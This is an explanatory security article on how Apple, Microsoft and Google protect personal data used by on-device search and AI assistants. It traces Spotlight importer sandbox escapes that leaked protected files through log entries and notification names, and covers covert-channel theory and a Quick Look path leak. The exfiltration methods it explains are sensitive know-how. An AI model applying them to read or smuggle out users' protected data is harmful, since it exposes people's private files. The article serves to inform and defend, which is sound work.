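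Macs are more exposed because logging out makes the keys unavailable, but locking the screen doesn't. Macs with Apple's own chips use the default protection level with a single key for the whole volume, and this encryption is tied to the user's login only if the user turns on FileVault. With FileVault on, the volume stays encrypted even if a thief moves the drive to another computer. The protection levels make no difference on an external drive, where all files, including the drive's Spotlight index, are accessible while the drive is mounted.

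None of this stops malware running under the user's account. While the user is logged in, the system decrypts a file for any process with permission to read it, and the process needs no decryption code of its own.

### Recall's enclave

Microsoft redesigned Recall in 2024 to protect its data even from much of Windows. Microsoft's *Update on Recall security and privacy architecture* (2024) describes a system built around an enclave, a region of memory that the rest of Windows can't read. The enclave depends on a hypervisor, a layer of software beneath Windows that controls which memory each part of the system can reach. Even the Windows kernel and users with administrator rights aren't supposed to be able to read the enclave.

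Suppose the user wants to find a recipe that they saw last week:

1. When the recipe was on the screen, Recall saved a snapshot and encrypted it with a key of its own.
2. The key stayed under the protection of the enclave and the PC's security chip, the Trusted Platform Module.
3. The user now opens Recall and signs in with Windows Hello, which recognises their face or fingerprint.
4. The enclave briefly decrypts the data it needs and searches the encrypted semantic index.
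5. The enclave returns the matching results to Recall's background service, and a separate program displays them.
6. After a while the authorisation expires, and the user has to sign in again.

The check therefore happens at each new session as well as when the PC starts. If the PC did not start securely, the chip does not release the keys. Recall runs only on PCs that meet Microsoft's standard for this kind of hardware protection. Users must first set up face or fingerprint recognition, but can later use a PIN as a fallback in case the sensor breaks.

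Recall's protection goes further than that of Spotlight's index files, which an administrator with Full Disk Access can open. An intruder who copies Recall's files gets only encrypted data, and another user of the same PC can't use the keys. Recall also limits how quickly a program can send queries. If malware tampers with Recall's security settings, the settings return to safe defaults.

Filters reduce how much sensitive data enters the store. Recall doesn't save private browsing in supported browsers, and it tries to leave out passwords, national ID numbers and payment card numbers. Users can also exclude particular apps and websites.

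The weak point is the handling of results, because the program that displays them runs outside the enclave and Microsoft classes it as untrusted. The background service has some extra protection, like that which Windows gives antivirus software, but it has to release whatever the user asks for. Microsoft says it aims to reduce the potential for theft outside normal use, which is a weaker promise than preventing it. Researchers later read Recall data after the enclave had released it.

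Microsoft says its own offensive security team spent months reviewing and attacking the design, and an outside company also tested it. In *Local Is Not a Sufficient Privacy Boundary*, Chung and Badhe (2026) studied the public documentation for several on-device AI systems. For Recall, they want evidence that deleting a snapshot also removes the text, vectors and index entries made from it, as well as any copies in backups. They ran no tests, so they have not shown that deletion fails.

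### Android's Private Compute Core

On Android, Google mainly restricts where software that analyses personal data can send it. *Private Compute Core Architecture* (Marchiori, de Haas and colleagues, 2022), a paper from Google, explains the design. Private Compute Core is an isolated part of the operating system that can receive on-screen text, notifications, contacts, location, microphone audio and the data that apps index with AppSearch.

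On phones that support it, a package called Android System Intelligence uses this data for features such as live captions and suggested replies. The package has permission to read text messages, the call log and contacts, to record audio, and to read AppSearch data from across the phone. Google considers this safe because the operating system enforces two restrictions.

Since Android 12, features in Private Compute Core have had no permission to use the internet. A fixed list also names the packages that may open a connection to Android System Intelligence or receive one from it. In 2022 the list held only a few, including the stores for contacts and media and the part of Android that draws the system's menus. The photo tool isn't on the list, so it can't connect to Android System Intelligence and request messages.

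Data that has to leave goes through another program, Private Compute Services, whose source code Google publishes. It supports three kinds of transfer:

- **Learning from many phones.** Each phone computes a result from its own data and sends that result without the data. The server can read only the total from many phones.
- **Private lookups.** A phone retrieves an item from a server without revealing which item it wanted.
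- **Downloads.** A phone fetches shared models from a list set in advance and can't upload anything this way.

A simple version of the first of these works with two phones. Suppose their results are 4 and 7, and they share the secret number 20. One sends 4 + 20 = 24 and the other sends 7 − 20 = −13. The server adds these to get the correct total, 11, but can't recover either phone's result. Practical systems use far more phones and have to handle some of them dropping out.

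Android's Private Compute Core, like Apple's sandboxed indexing worker, processes private data without network access. The worker on a Mac can run an importer from any developer, while Android checks the signature on each update to Android System Intelligence to make it hard for anyone to substitute another version.

Other apps can still receive certain results through Android's standard programming interfaces, which the list of permitted connections doesn't cover. Google says that Android limits how often apps can use these interfaces and what they can learn from them. Marchiori and colleagues also allow some conclusions drawn from the original data to leave under rules that the system enforces. Outsiders can check the permissions and the published code, but the features themselves can be closed source.

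Users can turn off personalisation based on app data, and developers can keep their AppSearch data out or mark a screen as secure so that the system can't capture it. The paper predates Magic Cue by almost three years, so it may not cover everything Google's newer assistants do.

### When a request leaves the device

Even if every local protection works, the assistant itself may send personal data to a server. On Apple devices this server is usually part of Private Cloud Compute.

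Which requests go to Private Cloud Compute depends on the feature. According to an Apple privacy notice dated 14 September 2026, for example, the device itself selects which notifications to put first, but it sends the description of a picture to Private Cloud Compute when the user wants an AI-generated image. If the user turns on Siri AI, any spoken or typed request may go there. Without Siri AI, none do, according to Apple's *Siri, Dictation & Privacy*, though some may still go to Apple's other servers.

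It is less clear how much personal data accompanies a request. Apple says that Apple Intelligence is designed to identify the data the model needs. For "When does my mum land?", that could be one message or several months of conversation with her. *Apple's Siri AI, or more shouting into the void about private agents* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, describes a hypothetical assistant that can see both a friend's allergy and a private conversation about that friend's affair. The user has to hope that the assistant picks the right fact for the occasion. Private Cloud Compute is meant to keep both facts from the server's operator, but it can't prevent the assistant from repeating the wrong one.

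The forum post *Spotlight semantic index & entity schemas* also asks whether any app content goes to Apple's servers to produce embeddings, but it got no reply. Apple says that app indexes remain on the device and that the Spotlight index works entirely there, which suggests that no app content is sent for this purpose.

#### What Apple promises about the servers

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* requires the servers to use personal data only to fulfil the request and to keep none of it after sending the reply, even in logs or for debugging. Apple's staff must never be able to see the data. Technical measures must enforce these rules, attackers must not be able to single out one user's requests, and outside researchers must be able to verify the software.

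The user's device does part of the enforcement. Before sending anything, it checks a cryptographic statement that identifies the server and the software it is running. Apple calls this attestation. The device does not trust software that Apple hasn't approved.

When Apple extended the system to Google's data centres in June 2026, it kept the same requirements and added a permanent record of all the Google hardware involved. For components that could leak data, it required proof of their software from at least two independent vendors. Apple said the Google servers would reach the full set of protections gradually, over a summer preview period.

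Chung and Badhe report that Private Cloud Compute keeps context from earlier turns of a conversation in an encrypted cache, which the servers can't read without keys from the user's device. This fits the promise that Apple can't read the data, but some encrypted data does remain on a server between turns.

#### What Apple keeps

The promise not to store data covers the contents of requests to Private Cloud Compute. Apple may record the approximate size of a request and its reply, the features involved and how long the request took.

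Siri has separate rules. Apple may keep the following for up to two years:

- the category of each request and whether Siri completed it
- details of the device and its settings
- the device's approximate location, if the user allows Siri to use it

Apple links these to a random identifier that changes several times an hour and isn't tied to the user's account. Siri may also send Apple the names and relationships of contacts, the names of people in Photos and the names of installed apps, to help interpret what the user said. Apple says it doesn't use this information for marketing.

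By default, Apple also stores search queries that go through Siri. If Siri looks up the mother's flight on the web, the flight number could leave the device in the query, even if her message stays on the device. Users can turn this storage off in the search settings.

#### What the transparency report shows

The optional report on Private Cloud Compute also covers requests from an Apple Watch and requests to outside AI services such as ChatGPT. MacRumors' *iOS 18.1* says users can choose a report covering the last 15 minutes or the last seven days. heise online's *Data protection report for Apple Intelligence is still rare* found that the exported file was often empty. An empty report can mean that the device sent nothing, but Apple warns that recent requests may also be missing if Face ID or Touch ID is temporarily disabled.

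Chung and Badhe note that the report can show where a request went and what the assistant passed to an outside tool. Users see the report only afterwards, so it gives them no chance to object. It also can't show what an outside service did with the data.

Apple also points to independent checks. Apple (2026) published an examination of the system it uses to provision its servers, or prepare them for use, covering May 2025 to April 2026. The examination doesn't test how the AI service handles requests. Researchers can also inspect the published server software for faults, but this doesn't guarantee that anyone has checked all of it.

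Chung and Badhe graded the documentation for Private Cloud Compute, Recall, Apple's on-device model interface and Android's equivalent, AICore, on a scale from 0 to 3. All four scored 1 for limiting data to what a task needs and 1 for preventing information from one part of a person's life from spreading into another. Chung and Badhe could not settle on a score for any of the four on telling users when data goes to a tool or server. Both work at Google, which competes with Apple and Microsoft, but Google's AICore did no better on these points. The grades are based on what companies have documented, so a system could protect users better or worse than its score suggests.

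### How the protections fare against four attackers

The table covers protections on the device and assumes that they work as designed. The thief has a locked device and no passcode. The ordinary app follows the system's normal procedures, even when access is refused, while same-user malware looks for ways around them. The last attacker runs code, such as a hostile importer on a Mac, inside the software that builds or serves the index.

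| Protection | Thief with a locked device | Ordinary app | Same-user malware | Code inside the indexing system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCC | No help if the thief reads the drive directly | Needs the user's consent | Blocks direct access, but not leaks from a process with permission | Little help, as the worker already has access |
| Entitlements | No help | Can't claim Apple's private permissions | Can't claim them, but can attack programs that have them | Give the worker its access |
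| System Integrity Protection | No help | Can't alter system files | Can't alter them, but can add an importer | Protects built-in importers only |
| Worker sandbox | No help | Not involved | Limits what an importer it installs can do | Blocks other files, the network and new programs, but not every covert channel |
| Separate indexes for each app | No help | Can search only its own donated content | Can search only its own donated content | No help inside the service that holds them all |
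| Apple file and index encryption | Strong before first unlock on an iPhone, weaker afterwards; a Mac needs FileVault | No help while the user is logged in | No help while the user is logged in | No help while it indexes |
| Recall's enclave | Keeps the keys locked | Can't read stored snapshots | Can't read the store, but may reach released results | Outside the enclave, sees only released results |
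| Private Compute Core | Not designed for this | Can't connect unless listed | Can't connect unless listed | Has no direct internet access |

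## How did Spotlight plug-ins leak protected files?

As late as September 2025, ordinary software on a Mac could install a Spotlight importer that read files the software itself could not open. The sandbox was supposed to keep the importer from passing anything on, but researchers found at least four ways around it.

| Found by | Made public | What carried the contents out | Apple's fix |
|---|---|---|---|
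| Csaba Fitzl | March 2025 | Not public | macOS 15.2, 14.7.5 and 13.7.5 |
| Microsoft ("Sploitlight") | July 2025 | The importer's own entries in the system log | macOS 15.4 |
| Microsoft's researchers, after that fix | 2025 | Log entries from another part of macOS | Possibly macOS 15.7.2 and 26.1 |
| Patrick Wardle | September 2025 | The names of system notifications | Unconfirmed |

(macOS 26 came directly after macOS 15, because Apple changed its numbering in 2025.)

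### How an importer gets its access

TCC stops the photo-renaming tool from opening the database where the Photos app keeps places and faces. But the tool can add an importer to Spotlight and declare that the importer handles databases of that kind. When Spotlight indexes the database, the indexing worker opens it and runs the importer on it. TCC checks only the worker, which is Apple's own program and has permission, and not the tool that supplied the importer.

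The importer now has the file's contents, and the sandbox blocks the obvious ways of passing them on. But the importer can still cause side effects that the tool can observe, such as a log entry.

Microsoft describes the problem as a blurred line between the operating system and code that isn't part of it. Apple can't write an importer for every file format that other companies invent, so it has a practical reason to allow outside code. Fitzl, a macOS security researcher, published a list of 25 importers from his own Mac. Twenty-one came with the system and covered formats such as PDFs, images, fonts and calendars. The other four came with separate apps, including Microsoft Outlook and Evernote.

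Other design choices made the access easier to abuse. Because macOS didn't require importers to be signed, an attacker could change which file types an importer was registered to handle without rebuilding it. Microsoft also found that a program could determine a protected file's type without permission to open the file. A program could also have Spotlight index a folder that the program couldn't read, so the attacker didn't have to wait for the user to change something there.

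### From a persistence trick to a privacy problem

Wardle, the researcher behind Objective-See, raised the idea in 2015 in a talk he had prepared for Black Hat, a large security conference, about how Mac malware might improve. He pointed out that macOS loads importers automatically inside a trusted system process, so malware written as an importer could keep running with little chance of anyone noticing, and that Spotlight would pass it files as the user created or opened them.

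Reading those files was less useful to attackers in 2015 than it later became. TCC "was not really a thing" yet, as Wardle puts it, and malware could usually open the user's documents directly. When Apple later began to require the user's consent for this access, importers became a way to bypass that requirement.

Fitzl began studying importers in 2019 out of a similar interest in how malware stays on a Mac. He found Wardle's slides but no account of anyone trying the idea, so he built an importer for e-books and described the results in *Beyond the good ol' LaunchAgents*.

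Fitzl's importer could read each e-book that Spotlight gave it and copy the book to its own temporary folder. The sandbox blocked everything else he tried, including loading a web page. He got essentially the same results on Yosemite, a macOS version from 2014. He concluded that an importer was of limited use by itself, but could be part of a larger piece of malware or become more useful if someone found a way out of the sandbox.

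He also checked whether a website could install an importer on a visitor's Mac. Apps can contain importers, and macOS often registers them as soon as the app is on the disk. Safari unpacks some downloads automatically, so visiting a hostile page might have been enough to install one. In his test, macOS did not register an importer that arrived this way. When he downloaded an importer and moved it into place by hand, Gatekeeper, the macOS feature that checks downloaded software, showed a warning.

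These tests support the usual assumption that the attacker already has software running on the Mac. They are less reassuring about malware that is already there, because Gatekeeper's warning depended on a mark that macOS had put on the downloaded file.

Microsoft wrote in 2025 that the sandbox does not let an importer write to any file other than the one it is indexing, which would rule out a copy in the temporary folder. Apple may have tightened the rule by then, or Microsoft may have left out a minor exception. Neither Fitzl nor Apple has publicly linked this folder to the leak that Fitzl reported later.

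### Fitzl's reports to Apple

Fitzl eventually found a way out of the sandbox, which made it possible to read user files that TCC was by then protecting. He says he first reported the problem during the era of macOS Big Sur, released in late 2020. He also taught the technique in a training course section on bypassing TCC with Spotlight importers. He made these comments in July 2025 posts that the developer Michael Tsai quoted on his blog.

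Fitzl says he then reported it again and Apple fixed it as CVE-2024-54533 (a CVE number is a public identifier for one security flaw). INCIBE's *CVE-2024-54533* (2025), an entry in the database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, repeats Apple's explanation that it addressed "a permissions issue" with "additional sandbox restrictions". The security company Rapid7 (2025) lists the flaw under Spotlight. Neither entry mentions importers; Fitzl and Wardle made that link. The kind of channel Fitzl used is not public.

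Apple fixed the flaw in macOS 15.2 and, for two older systems, in versions 14.7.5 and 13.7.5. The public entry is dated 31 March 2025, the day Apple released macOS 15.4, which fixed the leak that Microsoft found.

Bar Or and colleagues, the Microsoft researchers, used macOS 15.3.2 as their example of a system without the fix for the leak they found. That version came after 15.2, so it already contained the fix for Fitzl's leak. Apple had apparently closed one way out of the sandbox and left another open. Fitzl said of Microsoft's discovery, "Looks like it still wasn't fixed properly."

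He says Apple "failed to fix this so many times," but Apple hasn't published its own history of his reports, so outsiders can't tell whether it rejected the first one, tried to fix it and failed, or fixed something narrower than he had described.

### Sploitlight

Microsoft named the leak it found Sploitlight, and Apple assigned it CVE-2025-31199. A hostile importer could leak a protected file by writing it piece by piece to the system log, where programs record errors and events.

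The sandbox had strict rules about files and network connections, but those rules didn't cover log entries. Apple had a good reason to let importers write to the log, because developers need a record of what went wrong when an importer crashes on certain files.

Microsoft's researchers began with the downloads folder and later moved to the pictures folder, where Photos keeps its databases. They wrote a program that automated the process and gave it to Apple. In Microsoft's demonstration, the program found and read Photos files even though the app that launched it had no permission to see them. Microsoft published its account on 28 July 2025, almost four months after Apple fixed the flaw.

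#### What the Photos databases hold

Microsoft focused on two databases in the pictures folder, which it describes as caches used by Apple Intelligence. They can contain much more than where and when someone took a picture.

| Kind of data | What an attacker could find |
|---|---|
| Places | Coordinates and altitude, with times, plus addresses or place names that the software worked out |
| Photo metadata | The camera or phone model, exposure settings and where the picture is stored |
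| People | Recognised faces, pictures grouped by person, and contact names if the user had tagged them |
| Activity | Which images were screenshots, saved from elsewhere or shared, and groups of pictures from events such as birthdays |
| Albums | The user's albums and their contents, and the participants in shared albums |
| Deleted items | Metadata on recently deleted photos and videos |
| Subjects | Labels such as "dog" or "document" |
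| Searches | Past queries in the Photos app |

The stolen database can include data about people who have never used the Mac or granted any permission, such as a friend in a shared album or a child whose face the owner has tagged.

The records can also be revealing in combination. A series of coordinates might show that someone visits a certain street every Thursday, and the face groups might show whom they meet there. Because Apple's software has already done the sorting, an attacker doesn't have to infer such things from thousands of pictures.

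#### What Microsoft demonstrated and what it inferred

Reports of Sploitlight often treat everything on Microsoft's list as equally proven, but the evidence falls into several grades.

Microsoft demonstrated that an importer could read the Photos files and pass on their contents. It also showed an example of the metadata in them, which included a picture's file name, title, description, location and date. The evidence about the metadata is solid because anyone who obtains a complete database can examine it with existing tools. The table above describes what such databases can hold. How much a given database contains depends on its owner, who may have tagged no faces and turned off location for the camera.

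The claim about other devices is an inference from how iCloud syncs face tags and other metadata. Each device still has its own database. The leak can expose some information from the phone, but it doesn't give the attacker access to the phone itself.

The evidence is weakest for email summaries. Microsoft says an attacker could "just as easily" read other cached files from Apple Intelligence, such as summaries of emails and notes written with ChatGPT, but it published no demonstration. The claim is plausible because the worker has permission to read nearly all files, but Spotlight would also have to index the cached file and use the attacker's importer to do it.

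The same caution applies to the chats, email and location data that Bar Or and colleagues listed in their talk as further targets. They based their argument on the worker's broad access, and they are right that it can access all but a few files. However, Wardle later found that some files the worker can access were hard to obtain in practice.

### Apple's fix, and the leak that followed it

Apple filed the fix for Sploitlight under logging rather than Spotlight. Bar Or and colleagues asked on a slide in their talk, "Why is this under 'logging'?" The classification suggests that Apple saw the fault in the log's contents, not in the system that lets unsigned importers read protected files. The researchers had demonstrated a leak only on the Mac, but Apple also released the fix for iPhones, iPads and its Vision Pro headset, probably because the devices share the logging software.

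The fix stopped an importer from leaking a file through its own log entries. Bar Or then noticed that other parts of macOS, including the sandbox, were still writing to the log. When an importer tries something forbidden, the sandbox blocks the attempt and may log it. If that record includes a detail that the importer chose, the importer can put information into the log without writing there itself.

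The researchers called this variant Sploitlight 2.0 and showed that it leaked data after the patch. The sandbox blocks the attempted action, but the data leaks through the record of the refusal. Apple presumably keeps this record so that developers and investigators can see what a program attempted.

Apple's March 2025 fix dealt with one kind of log entry, and the demonstration suggests that it did not separate importers from the log. Bar Or and colleagues concluded more broadly that importers have design issues and lack any enforcement of digital signatures.

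### Wardle's leak on macOS 26

On 15 September 2025, Wardle published another way out of the sandbox, which worked on the new macOS 26. It used system notifications, which are short signals that programs broadcast so that other programs can react, for example when a download finishes (not the messages that appear in a corner of the screen). Each signal has a name, and some can carry additional data.

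Apple had anticipated part of the risk. If sandboxed code posts a notification with additional data attached, macOS discards the notification. macOS does allow notifications with only a name, which Apple seems to have considered harmless, but the sender can choose the name and put data in it.

Wardle had found the underlying weakness years earlier. In 2018 he showed that a sandboxed app could receive notifications from across the system and use them to follow which apps the user installed, which files were in use and what the user downloaded. Apple had blocked sandboxed apps from listening to everything at once, but an app could still sign up for each notification by name. He expected Apple to fix this. In 2025 he used the same gap in the opposite direction, to send information out of the sandbox. (He describes the bug as almost a decade old, although by his own account he presented it in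 2018.)

#### What the test established

Wardle tested the leak on macOS 26 release candidates, the near-final versions Apple issues before public release. He used his own work machine and two virtual machines. The program that installed the importer and received the signals did not have Full Disk Access and could not open the target file directly.

The target was a database in which macOS records the user's activity. To explain why it matters, Wardle quoted the AI chatbot Claude's description of it as holding app usage and a detailed history of Safari browsing. Bar Or and colleagues also name this database as a source of information about the user's activity.

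Wardle's importer passed on the file's name and its first 64 bytes. This proved that protected contents could leak, but the demonstration did not extract any browsing history, because the file is a SQLite database and the first 100 bytes of that format are a header that describes the file. Wardle reasonably argues that the method doesn't depend on which bytes it sends, and that in theory it could leak any file that Spotlight indexes.

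#### Wardle's caveats

Wardle listed four limits on this bug. Two apply to any hostile importer. The attacker must already have software on the Mac, and that software must suppress the alert about new importers.

More importantly, an importer can't reach every file. If Spotlight already has an importer for a file type, another one generally can't replace it. This qualifies Microsoft's conclusion that an attacker could read "arbitrary files" from protected folders. PDFs and ordinary photos have importers from Apple and may be relatively safe, but an app's internal database often has none, and these databases are where apps keep the most organised information about their users.

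Some files also seem to have become harder to reach in macOS 26. Wardle saw Spotlight index the main Photos database once but couldn't make it happen again, although it had been easy on macOS 15. One way of forcing Spotlight to reindex files no longer worked, though another did. He couldn't tell whether Apple had made these changes for security or for speed. His test does not show that the richest target in Microsoft's research was still exposed on macOS 26.

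The last limit is speed. The importer sends one byte at a time, and Wardle thinks it would probably be impractical to copy a database of several gigabytes. He gives no transfer rate, but suppose that the channel carried 10,000 bytes per second:

| File | Size | Time |
|---|---|---|
| A short note | 2,000 bytes | 0.2 seconds |
| A small database | 5 million bytes | About 8 minutes |
| A large database | 2 billion bytes | About 2.3 days |

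A slow channel protects large files much better than small ones. It is also unreliable when several files leak at once, because Spotlight tends to run several workers in parallel and their signals get mixed together. Wardle calls the technique a case study that is probably not the best way to get data out, and expects future research to find more reliable methods.

### Did Apple close these routes?

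Seven weeks after Wardle's article, Apple fixed another Spotlight flaw, CVE-2025-43409. Apple's *About the security content of macOS Sequoia 15.7.2* (2025), dated 3 November, credits a researcher called Kirin, Jonathan Bar Or of Microsoft, and an anonymous person. GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, records that macOS 26.1 contains the same fix. According to the same entry, the US cybersecurity agency CISA had recorded no exploitation of the flaw as of 4 November 2025.

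Apple describes only a permissions issue and "additional sandbox restrictions", the same words it used for Fitzl's flaw. It doesn't mention importers, logs or notifications.

Apple credited Bar Or, so this fix plausibly dealt with the variant he had demonstrated after the first patch. That would also explain why Apple filed it under Spotlight this time. But he could have reported a different Spotlight flaw, because a credit in Apple's notes does not identify what someone found.

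The evidence that Apple closed Wardle's route is even weaker. The timing fits, and so does the type of fix, since a new sandbox restriction could stop importers from posting notifications. GCVE also lists the versions he tested as affected. But Apple doesn't name him, although he had published his finding under his own name. No one appears to have published a repeat of his test on macOS 26.1 or later, so it remains uncertain whether the route is closed.

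North Pole Security says in *Prevent Spotlight Importer Exploits*, last updated on 18 December 2025, that macOS 26 "remained vulnerable" after Apple had patched macOS 15.4. The company doesn't specify a version of macOS 26, so the statement could describe the system as Wardle found it in September, or it could mean that macOS 26.1 had not solved the problem.

#### Later Spotlight fixes

Apple fixed more Spotlight flaws in 2026, and one of these updates might have closed the remaining routes. The published descriptions give little help:

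- In February, macOS 26.3 fixed a privacy flaw that let an app read sensitive data. Wiz's *CVE-2026-20612* credits the researcher Mickey Jin.
- In March, Apple fixed two flaws that exposed user data. According to Apple's *About the security content of macOS Tahoe 26.4* (2026), one was a permissions issue and the other was a logging issue, which Apple addressed by redacting data.
- In May, Apple's *About the security content of macOS Tahoe 26.5* (2026) listed another permissions flaw that could expose protected data.
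- In July, Apple fixed an error that let Spotlight read beyond the intended area of memory. Apple's *About the security content of macOS Tahoe 26.6* (2026) credits Fitzl.

The logging issue from March most resembles Sploitlight, but Apple credits neither Microsoft nor Wardle with finding it, and the description would also fit a careless log entry in Apple's own code. The July flaw looks different because a memory error is a programming mistake, whereas the known importer leaks used features that were working more or less as intended.

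A fix for Wardle's route might also appear under Libnotify, the part of macOS that handles the notifications he used. Apple thanks the researcher Ilias Morad for help with Libnotify in the notes for both 26.4 and 26.5, but doesn't describe the help. Version 26.6 fixed a Libnotify flaw that could crash apps. None of this is evidence that Apple stopped importers from sending signals.

#### Who can install an importer now?

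Wardle argued that Apple should focus on how plug-ins are installed, because the sandbox had proved hard to secure. At a minimum, he wanted Apple to require notarisation, in which a developer submits software to Apple for an automated security check before distributing it. He also suggested that macOS could block a new importer until the user approves it. Unlike a fix to the log, either rule would also help against leaks through channels that no one has discovered yet.

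There is no clear public evidence that Apple has adopted either rule. Importers were still part of macOS in July 2026. The Eclectic Light Company's *What has changed in macOS Tahoe 26.6?* (2026) notes that Apple left its rich text importer unchanged in that update.

macOS 27 would have been a natural occasion to change the rules, since Apple rebuilt much of Spotlight for it. The Eclectic Light Company's *mdimporter*, a page that collects the site's articles on importers, includes one from October 2026 about how the new system notices and indexes files. It suggests that importers still have some role, but not who may add one. Whether ordinary software can still install an unsigned importer on macOS 27 is therefore an open question, and a researcher with a test machine could probably answer it in an afternoon.

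## Why do search components keep leaking after fixes?

Apple has mostly fixed Spotlight leaks one route at a time, and researchers keep finding new ones. One reason is that a program that has to read a secret can pass it on through almost anything it affects. Computer scientists have known this since the early 1970s and still have no remedy that is both complete and practical. Search services also leak in a simpler way, by returning data to programs that shouldn't have access to it.

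### The confinement problem

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who gives private data to someone else's program, called a service, such as one that calculates a tax bill. The service must read the customer's data to do its job, but it might also pass the data to its owner. The confinement problem is how to run the service so that it can't pass the data to anyone except the customer.

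File permissions don't prevent these leaks, because they control only what the service may read. Leaks are also harder to notice than mistakes. Lampson pointed out that a service leaves evidence when it miscalculates a bill, but usually leaves none when it leaks the figures.

In Lampson's terms, a Mac user with a hostile Spotlight importer is the customer, the importer is the service, and whoever wrote it is the owner waiting for the data. Lampson sorted the possible leaks into three kinds, and each has a likely counterpart in Spotlight.

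| Kind of channel | Lampson's examples | Counterpart in Spotlight |
|---|---|---|
| Storage: something the service can change and another program can check | A file, a message to another process, a lock on a file | Log entries, names of notifications |
| Legitimate: output the service has to produce | The bill it sends the customer | The text and metadata an importer returns for the index |
| Covert: a side effect that nobody meant to carry information | How heavily the service loads the computer | Bursts of processor activity |

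Security researchers now often use "covert channel" for storage channels too, which is why the term also fits log entries and notification names.

In Lampson's file-lock example, a service leaks data without needing permission to write to any file. Some systems stop a program from writing to a file while another program is reading it. The service opens a file for reading to send a 1 and closes it to send a 0. Its owner's program then tries to write to the same file, which fails if the bit is 1 and succeeds if it is 0. The two programs stay in step by using locks on two more files to signal "bit ready" and "bit received".

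Using the computer's load as a signal is less reliable, because other programs affect the load too. But Lampson noted that a suitable code can get the message through however small the service's effect is, as long as it isn't zero. The simplest such code is repetition. Suppose one bit in ten arrives wrong. If the service sends each bit three times and the receiver takes the majority, a bit comes out wrong only when at least two of the three copies do:

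3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

The error rate falls from 10% to 2.8%, and the message takes three times as long. Noise therefore slows a leak without stopping it.

### Why closing channels one at a time isn't enough

Lampson's strictest rule was that a confined program may not call any other program, including the operating system, but he called this impractical. An importer has to request memory and the file's contents from macOS, and even harmless-looking requests like these can carry information.

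His more practical rule allows a confined program to call others, as long as each is either confined too or trusted not to leak. Someone then has to find and block every channel the trusted programs provide, and Lampson thought there was "not likely to be any rigorous way of identifying every channel" even in a moderately complex system.

*Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* states that a covert channel is typically a side effect of trusted software working properly. Sploitlight 2.0 relied on one such side effect, the log entries that the sandbox and other trusted parts of macOS wrote during normal operation. A developer who looks only for malfunctions could easily miss a channel like this.

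Lampson proposed letting the customer determine everything that goes into the remaining channels. For example, the customer could calculate the bill from published prices, and the service could only accept or reject the job. To hide changes in the computer's load, the operating system could slow the service down or add pointless disk activity. This works in principle but wastes much of the computer's capacity. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner replied in 1975 that system designers could close storage and legitimate channels with little penalty, but that closing covert ones would bring an "unreasonable performance penalty".

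By that reasoning, the known importer leaks are the kind that is easier to deal with, because log entries and notifications are both storage channels. Apple still has to find every such channel, and macOS has far more places to store data than a 1970s computer did.

For a customer who can accept some leakage, Lampson suggested a cheaper option, which is to limit how much information a channel can carry.

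### How much a slow channel can carry

A channel's capacity is the number of events per second multiplied by the bits each event carries. An event with 256 possible forms carries eight bits, or one byte, because 2⁸ = 256.

With one byte per notification, as in Wardle's test, and an assumed 1,000 notifications per second, the capacity would be:

1,000 events per second × 8 bits = 8,000 bits, or 1,000 bytes, per second

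| What the importer sends | Size | Time |
|---|---|---|
| One pair of map coordinates | 16 bytes | 16 milliseconds |
| "Mum lands Friday at six" | 23 bytes | 23 milliseconds |
| Coordinates of 20,000 photos | 320,000 bytes | About 5 minutes |
| A complete 1 GB database | 1 billion bytes | About 11.6 days |

Copying the whole database at this speed would take 11.6 days, which is hardly practical because the user would probably restart the Mac or install an update before it finished. But an attacker may need only the coordinates in the database, which show the owner's movements. The importer can extract them inside the indexing worker and send them in about five minutes.

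A slow channel does little to protect a small secret, even one inside a large file, if the attacker can extract the secret and send only that. Wardle's demonstration didn't select data this way, but the attacker could develop the selection step in advance on a database from their own Mac.

The same arithmetic shows why a speed limit is a poor defence for an index. To make a single pair of coordinates take a day to leak, Apple would have to limit the channel to one bit every 675 seconds, or about 11 minutes, because the pair has 16 × 8 = 128 bits and a day has 86,400 seconds. At that rate, the 1 GB database would take about 170,000 years to leak, but the log would be useless to a developer investigating an importer crash.

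### When a service answers the wrong program

Confinement matters when hostile code runs inside the indexing system, but an attacker can avoid it entirely if a trusted service returns the data on request.

Quick Look, which makes file previews and thumbnails on Apple's systems, keeps its own list of documents it has handled, such as files the user has previewed. Seriot (2026), in *Apple QuickLook Exposes iCloud Document Paths*, found that in iOS 27.0 an ordinary sandboxed app could get this list without a special entitlement and without the user seeing a prompt.

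One run on Seriot's test device returned the file names and folder paths of 72 documents in iCloud storage, including documents in other apps' folders. Each entry also had the file's size, a timestamp and identifiers for the document and its volume. The app received no file contents and couldn't open any of the documents.

File names can still reveal a lot. Someone who sees "biopsy results March.pdf" in a folder with a hospital's name can infer that someone had a biopsy without opening the file. According to Seriot, file names and folders can reveal medical, financial, identity, employment and location information, among other things. One of the real entries was for a certificate of fitness or aptitude, in French. The list covered only what Quick Look had indexed, so the count of 72 doesn't show how many documents were on the device, and another person's list could be much longer or shorter.

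The app reached the service through an interface that Apple leaves out of its public developer tools. Apple's App Store rules forbid apps from using such interfaces, so a reviewer might have caught a malicious app that tried this. Quick Look itself answered the request, so that review would have been a safeguard outside the phone.

Seriot reported the flaw on 15 September 2026, the day after iOS 27 came out. Apple fixed it as CVE-2026-86925 in version 27.2 of iOS and macOS, released on 26 October, 41 days after the report. Apple called it "an authorization issue", which suggests that Quick Look did not properly check whether the app was allowed to access the list.

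Neither Lampson's list of channels nor a speed limit would have helped here, because the app got all 72 entries in a normal reply. But a developer can fix this kind of flaw more conclusively than a covert channel, because a service can answer only a limited set of requests and someone can check each one.

### A similar mistake in 2004

Search services had this weakness before Spotlight existed. *Attacks on Local Searching Tools* (Nielson, Fogarty and Wallach, 2011) describes work at Rice University in late 2004 on Google Desktop Search, which indexed documents, emails and chats on Windows PCs. When the user searched Google's website, the program could add matching results from the PC to the page, each with a snippet of about 30 to 40 characters from the file.

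Google had thought about privacy. The program's local web server accepted connections only from the same PC. The researchers found no private data in the network traffic they recorded during a search, because the program added the snippets after Google's page had arrived.

The researchers then worked out what made the program add the snippets. They gave the browser a saved results page for one search while the user was searching for something else. The snippets matched the user's search, so the program was taking its search terms from the outgoing request. A short script also received snippets. The program evidently answered any request that looked like a Google search, whichever software on the PC had sent it.

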